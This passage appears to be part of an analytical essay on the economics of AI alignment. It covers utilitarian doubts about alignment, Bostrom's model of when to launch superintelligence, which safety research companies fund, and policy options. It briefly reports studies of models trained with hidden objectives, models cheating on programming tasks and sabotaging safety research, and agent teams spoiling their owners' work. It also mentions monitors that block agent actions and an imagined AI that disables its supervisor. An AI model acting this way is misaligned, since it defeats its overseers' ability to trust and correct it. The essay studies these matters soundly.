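The critic also doubts that people with aligned AIs would use them to maximise welfare. Aligned AIs would make people much richer, and people spend most of their money on themselves and their families. In one breakdown of a typical American household's spending, gifts and charity made up about 3%. Most people also eat meat, though many dislike the suffering it causes. If our descendants colonise space, they may do it for profit and may treat conscious AI workers no better than we treat chickens.

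The critic concludes that alignment's value to a total utilitarian is unclear and could be close to zero. This is a serious challenge to the argument that alignment matters only for the long-term future. Even if extra alignment decides whether humans or AIs shape the far future, we would still need a reason to think that humans would shape it better.

Some people reject the demand to weigh human and AI interests impartially. They care about human life and human values, expect most AIs not to share those values, and unapologetically prefer a future that reflects them. One critic regards this as favouritism towards our own species, but most people probably share the preference, and it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

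Others accept the utilitarian standard but expect AIs to do badly by it. The critic's argument is partly a response to Christiano, who thinks we are too quick to compare AIs to our children. He suggests that comparing them to companies would be just as accurate, in which case we should imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. The critic answers that even an AI with a silly goal might enjoy achieving it, as a person might enjoy buying an expensive watch.

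A third group thinks people will become more generous. Once everyone is extraordinarily rich, their selfish wants may be easy to satisfy, and most of their remaining wealth could go to moral projects. The critic points out that we are already many times richer than our ancestors and not obviously more generous.

The most convincing reply seems to be that people who stay in control can still change their minds. If they discover that AIs are conscious and deserve a large share of the future, they can give AIs that share, but they couldn't undo a takeover by unaligned AIs that turned out to feel nothing. The critic fairly objects that this is only reassuring if we trust people to choose well. But the less we know about AIs' inner lives, the more reason we have to avoid a decision we can't reverse.

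### Alignment isn't enough

Someone who firmly prefers a human future still can't rely on alignment to make it a good one. An AI might be aligned with the tasks people give it, with the values they hold now, or with the values they would hold after much more thought. Companies have good reasons to provide the first kind of alignment, because they can easily collect examples of good emails and working code, and customers pay for both. No customer is paying them for a just society, and examples of one are much harder to collect.

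An AI that does its tasks well might not do anything about war, the suffering of wild animals or the treatment of conscious machines unless someone asks it to. It could make some of these problems worse by giving people more power to act on mistaken beliefs. We presumably have moral blind spots, as medieval Europeans did. They would have found it hard to accept that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality, and AIs that served them faithfully might have helped them enforce their values for centuries.

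Alignment could also fail people alive today. A small group that aligned very powerful AI with itself might no longer need anyone else's work or consent. The group might look after everyone else generously, or it might impose plans they could never escape. The calculations about survival leave this out because they measure only whether people live or die.

### How long to wait

People who care about the living and people who care about the far future disagree most sharply about how long to delay very powerful AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers this question only from the point of view of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and who may die from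 the operation but will die of the disease without it.

He starts with a very simple choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. If it goes well, people stop ageing and keep the low death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy as long as:

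**(1 − risk of death) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the limit falls to 33%.

Very few people would accept a 97% chance of dying soon in exchange for a 3% chance of living to well over 1,000. Later versions of Bostrom's model account for this by allowing people to value an extra year less when they already have hundreds. His results show how much risk someone might rationally accept if they cared only about people alive now and expected AI to cure ageing, though he writes that the results don't by themselves imply any particular policy. Jones mentions a similar result from his earlier work, in which fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI lowered the death rate.

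We could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's model, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. If launching now would carry a 50% risk and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the risk after one year is 45%. A person then has a 97.5% chance of living until the launch and a 55% chance of surviving it, or about 54% overall, so waiting is better than launching now with a 50% chance of survival. But if the risk starts at 1%, a year's research lowers it only to 0.9%, and the person is more likely to die during the wait than to be saved by it.

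The best delay for people alive today therefore depends on how risky a launch would be now and how quickly research is reducing that risk:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

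A lot of risk can remain after these delays. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it is still about 19% after the recommended 9.4 years. Waiting another 20 years would lower it to about 2%, but about 39% of the people still alive at that point would die in the meantime. Someone who cares only about existing people would reject the extra wait. A longtermist might gladly accept it, because losing 20 years matters very little to the far future compared with extinction, which could eliminate that future entirely. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, from this impersonal point of view, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. He leaves this point of view out of his new paper.

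Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom tries to calculate. Other critics doubt that superintelligence is the best way to extend life and would rather fund ageing research directly. People may also care more about their grandchildren's survival than about living extra centuries themselves. Bostrom replies that young people love their parents and grandparents too, so these preferences may roughly cancel out.

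Both sides nevertheless have strong reasons to want better safety research. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by half each year instead of by a tenth, the best delay for existing people falls from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 3%. People alive today would get the benefits sooner and be much more likely to survive to enjoy them, and future generations would be much more likely to exist.

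Bostrom also recommends, in many cases, a short pause after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of extrapolating from weaker ones, and he expects safety to improve especially quickly at that stage. Good tests would let developers release a safe system early and hold back a dangerous one. This works only if the tests can detect hidden misalignment and the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails.

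Better safety research might also encourage some developers to take more risks. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* describes how selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity, and warns that spreading safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely as a result. Suppose a developer is willing to launch any system with less than a 50% chance of killing everyone. Its current system has a 60% chance, so it holds back. If somebody then publishes an alignment method that lowers the chance to 40%, the developer will launch.

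## What companies will and will not fund

Somebody has to pay for research on a new alignment method before a developer can launch a system that uses it. If companies pay mainly for what customers, regulators and the public can see, they are likely to spend freely on making models helpful and much less on finding out whether a model has aims of its own. They are likely to be especially reluctant to fund research that would benefit everyone or whose results could help someone sue them. Companies keep a lot of their research secret, but their publications and a few spending figures allow a rough check of these predictions.

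### What three companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large public archive, and kept papers on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the best fit among 11 research areas.

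For each area, they also judged what a company would gain from the research. It might improve the company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. They left out the values of founders and staff, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise.

| Research area | Papers | Main effects on a company |
|---|---|---|
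| Better use of human feedback, including RLHF | 31 | Much more helpful products |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Easier hiring, and perhaps better models later |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Sales for high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence to show regulators |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Little gain, and possibly less capable agents |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products, if the methods work |
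| Safety by design | 2 | Little gain in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Help with privacy law and safety rules |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little gain, and possible legal trouble |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Agents that cooperate better |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | The option of using models that may be misaligned |

Of the 80 papers, 50 are on human feedback, robustness and evaluations, which all have fairly direct commercial benefits. Seven are on power-seeking, honesty, model organisms and control, which have more to do with hidden aims. This is roughly what the weak version of the long-term-only argument predicts.

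Interpretability fits less well, because it came second even though most customers would never notice progress in it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive interpretability work attracts talented researchers. But they point out that Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so its values and history may explain their number better than any incentive all companies share.

The count has some weaknesses. A paper may represent a month's work or several years'. Companies also have reasons to hide research that would help competitors or attackers, so they may do even more commercially useful work than the table shows. The same people counted the papers and judged the incentives, which makes the close match between the counts and the incentives a little less convincing.

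Publishing many papers doesn't guarantee useful research, either. Companies want evaluations that satisfy regulators, but they also want their models to pass. They could pay outsiders to design the tests, as they pay accountants to audit their books, but an outsider who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on them. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought governments and donors should fund evaluations even though companies already did.

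### The three areas expected to stay neglected

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They have been partly right.

*Model organisms* are models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, in order to study it. The name comes from biology, where researchers use mice when experiments on people would be too difficult or dangerous. Such work could alarm the public, and a company that has shown how its products might be unsafe may look negligent if they later cause harm. Delaney and colleagues expected these risks to deter most companies, but thought Anthropic might continue the work because its researchers had pioneered the field.

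Anthropic continued this work, and in March 2025 it described a model it had trained to have a hidden objective, which three of four teams of researchers discovered. In November 2025 it reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research. OpenAI published related work that year on how training a model to give bad advice in one area can make it misbehave much more widely.

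This research was more relevant to companies' products than Delaney and colleagues expected. Customers dislike agents that cheat on programming tasks, so a company has a reason to find out what else such cheating leads to. The same studies could also help researchers detect hidden aims, which suggests that which research is commercial and which is neglected can change as products change.

*Multi-agent safety* deals with failures that arise when AI systems interact. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take more interest as they sold more agents, but thought uncertainty about who was to blame for failures would hold them back. DeepMind had already done relevant work that their search missed. Since then, Vaid's experiments and cheating by DeepMind's mathematics agents have shown that a team of agents can spoil the work its owner wants done. A company that sells the whole team has good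 reason to fix that. It has much less reason to study how its agents might collude with a competitor's, because each company could blame the other, and working together might raise antitrust concerns.

Delaney and colleagues' forecast of what companies wouldn't do seems to have held up best for *safety by design*, which means looking for ways to build AI that are fundamentally safer than today's. One approach is to prove mathematically that a system's risk is below some limit. Companies have little reason to pay for such work while their existing methods keep producing better models, but governments and philanthropists are funding it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into the mathematical approach, and in 2025 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs, with about $30 million from donors.

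Control has grown a great deal, at least in practice. Delaney and colleagues had expected it to grow if outside researchers showed that it worked. By August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's monitoring system was checking its agents' actions before they took effect and blocking about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and people reviewed the 50 or so most serious. Anthropic uses these agents for its own research, so it has an immediate interest in stopping them from doing damage.

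### Harms to today's users

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found that companies publish surprisingly little about harms to their present customers. This suggests that companies neglect more than distant dangers.

One study of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities, classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies' work increasingly concerned alignment and testing before a model's release. Only about 4% of all the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship, six of the companies' papers covered behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

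Strauss and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the companies have detailed records of how people use their products, but publishing evidence of harm could hurt sales or help someone suing them. The second is that some of the people who shaped these companies' research worried more about future catastrophes than about everyday harms, and so steered it towards alignment even where customers might have preferred something else.

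The universities devoted about 6% of their papers to the same subjects, only slightly more than the companies did, so commercial motives can't explain the whole gap. Academics may also have lacked the data, which companies rarely share. The search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it would have missed papers that used other words, and work companies did on their products without writing a paper. For example, OpenAI responded to its flattering chatbot by withdrawing the update and changing its training.

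Still, the finding shows that companies don't always study what customers can observe. A company may prefer not to investigate a harm that customers could notice but haven't yet blamed on its product. Companies have a similar reason to avoid research on hidden aims, because finding them creates a record that the company knew.

### How much goes to safety

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that the team had never received that much. The promise was presumably easier to break because no customer had bought anything that depended on it.

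Outsiders can also rarely check such promises. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to estimate safety's share of research from the titles on the companies' research pages. It seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But one reader pointed out that the search had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another objected that companies publish very little of their research on improving their best models, so nobody can work out safety's share of the total from what they publish.

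Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures that companies could report about their own research. The most relevant is the share of computing power used for safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* puts this at about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. According to IT之家, the company warned that this share doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research often needs much less computing power than training a leading model. The figure also covers only one week at a company known for its interest in safety.

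Even a small share of an AI company's computing budget can be a lot of money. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, and 6% of that half went to safety, Anthropic would be spending about $300 million a quarter on computing for safety, before salaries. Shulman and Thornley's figure for the whole world in 2020 was less than $100 million a year. The real amount could be quite different, because Anthropic may divide its computing in another way, and Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three AI companies has no category for safety.

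In December 2022, Christiano predicted that 5–50% of total investment would go to what he would call alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, expected 1–5% that month. He also thought it would be hard to distinguish spending on alignment from spending on public relations after a small accident.

Anthropic's 6% is just inside Christiano's range, but it is a share of research computing, not of total investment. If research uses half of Anthropic's computing power, the share of all its computing is 3%, which is inside Alfour's range. But OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches, and counting that as alignment would raise OpenAI's share considerably. Christiano had predicted part of this difficulty when he said he expected Alfour to look at the spending and conclude that much of it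 wasn't real alignment.

Alfour was more worried about how well the money would be spent. He thought funders were bad at recognising useful alignment research, so a company could be sincerely concerned, spend a lot and still achieve little. Figures for computing power can't show whether he was right.

Christiano also guessed that companies would slow down by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. OpenAI's two completed pauses in 2026 lasted less than a month in total. Christiano predicted the longer delays for cases with more alarming evidence than companies have seen so far, such as an AI that behaves well until it can disable the person supervising it.

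### Should donors fund something else?

If companies will pay for profitable alignment research anyway, a donor who pays for it may only save them some money. *Counterfactual funding* is money for research that would not have been spent if a given funder had stayed out, and donors who want to make a difference should care about it. In its simplest form:

**value of a grant = benefit of the research × chance that nobody else would have done it in time**

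Suppose a donor can afford to fund one of two projects. The first would do 10 units of good, but there is a 90% chance that companies will eventually do it themselves. The second would do only 4 units, with a 10% chance that companies will do it. If any work the companies do would be done in time, the first grant is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit and the second is worth 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so the donor should fund the second project because it is more neglected, even though the research itself does less good.

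Now suppose there is a 40% chance that companies would act too late. The chance that they complete the first project in time falls from 90% to 54%, so a grant for it is worth 4.6 units, compared with about 3.8 for the second project. Funding research that companies will eventually want can therefore make sense if the research is urgent enough.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch put a version of the counterfactual argument to Christiano in 2021. Technology companies worth trillions of dollars were already trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted, and Critch didn't expect them to stop. He thought new researchers could do more good by studying how AI systems serving people with different interests might bargain, cooperate and govern one another. He didn't want Christiano or other existing alignment researchers to quit, since companies still needed them.

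None of Delaney and colleagues' 80 papers covers multi-agent safety, which gives Critch some support. But Christiano had good reasons to disagree. Companies weren't yet doing much of the alignment work he had in mind, so a few people could make a large difference. Training researchers also takes years, and AI might progress too quickly for companies to catch up later. Finally, he expected customers to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that performed well and passed the best available audits, so commercial pressure might never produce enough alignment. Critch's argument works best when customers can see whether research has succeeded, which they can't do for most of the research Christiano was discussing.

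One critic suspected that interpretability was popular because its tools helped companies find inefficiencies in their models and make more capable ones, even if researchers believed they were saving the world. The critic compared it to the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak. The programme had military value because a rocket that can reach a chosen spot on the Moon uses much the same technology as a missile that can reach a chosen Soviet city.

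Some people objected that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that spacecraft for carrying people had little military use. Some also doubted that interpretability had yet made any important contribution to capabilities. The critic pointed to Hyena, a more efficient language model design whose creators had used tests from interpretability research, but others weren't convinced that it mattered much. Their simpler explanation for the field's popularity was that it offers clear projects with quick feedback and teaches skills that employers pay well for.

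One commenter, drawing partly on personal experience, guessed that directly commercial reasons explained less than half of AI companies' funding for safety staff whose stated aim was preventing a catastrophe. They agreed that companies do a lot of other safety work for commercial reasons, and that much of it barely affects the risk of an AI takeover.

If that guess is right, companies do fund some research that doesn't directly make money. They may do it to attract staff, to look responsible, or because their leaders are worried. Amodei, for example, has argued that AI is advancing faster than interpretability, and that researchers must move quickly for interpretability to mature in time to matter. A chief executive would have less need to make that case if every company already expected to profit from the research. But funding that depends on a leader's convictions is easier to cut when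 a company is short of money, so donors can't assume it will last.

Donors also shouldn't treat neglect as proof that research is valuable, because companies sometimes ignore a subject when the research isn't working, not only when they can't profit from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years trying to define concepts such as agency precisely enough to design safer AI, which had very little commercial appeal. It moved away from this work because it grew increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

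### When safety research makes a launch more likely

Some alignment research could even increase the total risk, because a developer may launch a system once a published method brings the danger below the developer's limit. When people take more risks because they feel safer, economists call it *risk compensation*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving more dangerously. Later research mostly found a smaller effect than he did, but AI developers could behave similarly.

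The effect depends on how risky the system was to begin with. Suppose a developer launches any system it thinks has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new alignment method cuts every system's risk by a third.

| Risk without the method | Risk with it | What the developer does | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6% | Launches either way | Falls by 3 percentage points |
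| 12% | 8% | Launches only with the method | Rises by 8 percentage points |
| 30% | 20% | Holds back either way | None |

The method does harm only in the middle row, where it takes the system across the developer's limit. Even there, the harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the safer launch replaces a rival's launch that would have carried a 12% risk, the method reduces the danger as long as the rival's launch was more than two-thirds likely. If the developer would otherwise have spent an extra year on safety and launched with a 2% risk, the method still does harm, but it raises the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points instead of eight.

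The objection is therefore valid but limited. It is strongest when everyone would otherwise wait, and when the new method is good enough to permit a launch but not to make it safe.

The problem also becomes much more serious if the developer misjudges the risk. Suppose it estimates the risk of catastrophe from the failures it can see. Better training halves those failures, so its estimate falls from 12% to 6% and it launches. But if most of the danger came from hidden aims that the training didn't change, the true risk is still close to 12%. Commercial pressure encourages training that fixes visible failures, so the alignment work that companies fund most willingly could sometimes make a catastrophe more likely.

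Research that measures risk can have the opposite effect. If a better test showed that a system's risk was 20% rather than the estimated 6%, this developer would hold the system back. That is a good reason for donors to fund tests for hidden misalignment as well as methods for reducing it. A test that wrongly reassured the developer would do more harm than no test.

### What safety start-ups can sell

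One remedy is to make more kinds of safety profitable. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston compares AI safety to cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry that makes people willing to do business online. Ralston used to run the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs a fund for safety start-ups. Its investments include Lucid Computing, which verifies where an AI system is running; the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for agents; and Chimera Cybersecurity, which protects small businesses from attacks.

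Start-ups can raise money from investors who would never donate to a charity, and their customers soon tell them whether a product is useful. Start-ups could also build cheap tools that make neglected research easier. Most start-ups fail, but investors expect that and can fund many different ideas at once.

But these three companies mostly address problems that a buyer already knows about. The insurance standards are a partial exception, because insurers may test for other problems. Some start-ups also sell interpretability tools, which might one day reveal a model's hidden aims. To survive until then, they have to sell something customers can use now.

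That encourages start-ups to focus on familiar dangers. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) reported in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that the attack on Hugging Face had led to discussion of rogue AI, while AI companies moved to make money from cyber-defence. Ralston accepts that existential threats from misaligned AI are unlikely to "yield to purely profit-driven solutions". He thinks they need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research.

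### Public money

Public funding suits research that helps everyone, and it lets researchers publish results that would embarrass a company. Britain already funds some alignment research as well as safety by design.

The sums are still small. The £59 million for safety by design is less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Some neglected research is cheap, and developing a good mathematical idea may require no special computers. But researchers can't study the hidden aims of the most capable models without access to those models, and a grant can't provide that access unless the companies cooperate.

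Strauss and colleagues propose rules that would give outsiders access to records of how AI systems behave in use. Approved academics would see limited samples, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, companies would get some legal protection, as banks do when they report suspicious payments in good faith. The protection would remove one of the main reasons for a company not to look for problems, but too much of it could weaken the company's reason to fix them.

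Philanthropists can move faster than governments, but their wealth often depends on the industry they are trying to make safer. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the value of the leading AI companies fell by 80%. A donor with $1 billion, of which $800 million was in AI shares, would be left with $360 million. The loss might matter less if the crash also slowed AI down. But such donors aren't an independent backup, because they could lose much of their money just when companies were cutting their own safety budgets.

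### Rules for every competitor

A company that would like to spend more on safety may hesitate because its competitors won't spend more too. Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion, and a company that runs it alone also loses $3 billion in sales to faster rivals, for a total cost of $4 billion. If a law made every company run an equivalent programme, none would fall behind and each would pay only $1 billion. A company could therefore benefit from the law even if it would strongly oppose funding the programme alone.

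Without such a law, safety research might even help reckless companies, because cautious companies would adopt each new precaution and slow down while the others ignored it and took the lead. This argument is weaker when the precaution improves the product, because reckless companies would then want it too. But it applies well to expensive checks for faults that customers can't see. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders think the race may be incompatible with safety. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that competitive pressure led Anthropic to weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

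The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to give a minimum share of their computing power to safety research that outsiders can inspect. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models where that computing power could come from. A regulator can take it from research on capabilities or from customers, who would get less service. In the main version of the model, taking it from customers and using it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. This comes within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

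These numbers depend on assumptions about how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody knows. But the model suggests why a company might need a rule that also applies to its competitors. If it moved computing power from its customers to safety while its competitors didn't, many of those customers would leave.

Regulators would also have to catch companies that cheated. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and let auditors check the records. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power without a rule and 20% with one. They think strong auditing could limit errors to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. That would be accurate enough to confirm such a large cut, but a 6% error could hide a safety programme as large as Anthropic's.

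Companies will also try to influence the rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thought a leaked draft of an AI bill written by Anthropic wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company may sincerely want its competitors to share the cost of safety and still prefer a rule it can easily meet.

A minimum share for safety would be particularly easy to meet if companies could choose what to count. They could count better RLHF, which they would have paid for anyway, and report a large increase in safety research without learning anything new about their models' aims. A rule meant to fund the research that the market neglects would have to specify that research, and auditors would have to understand it well enough to recognise work that only resembles it.
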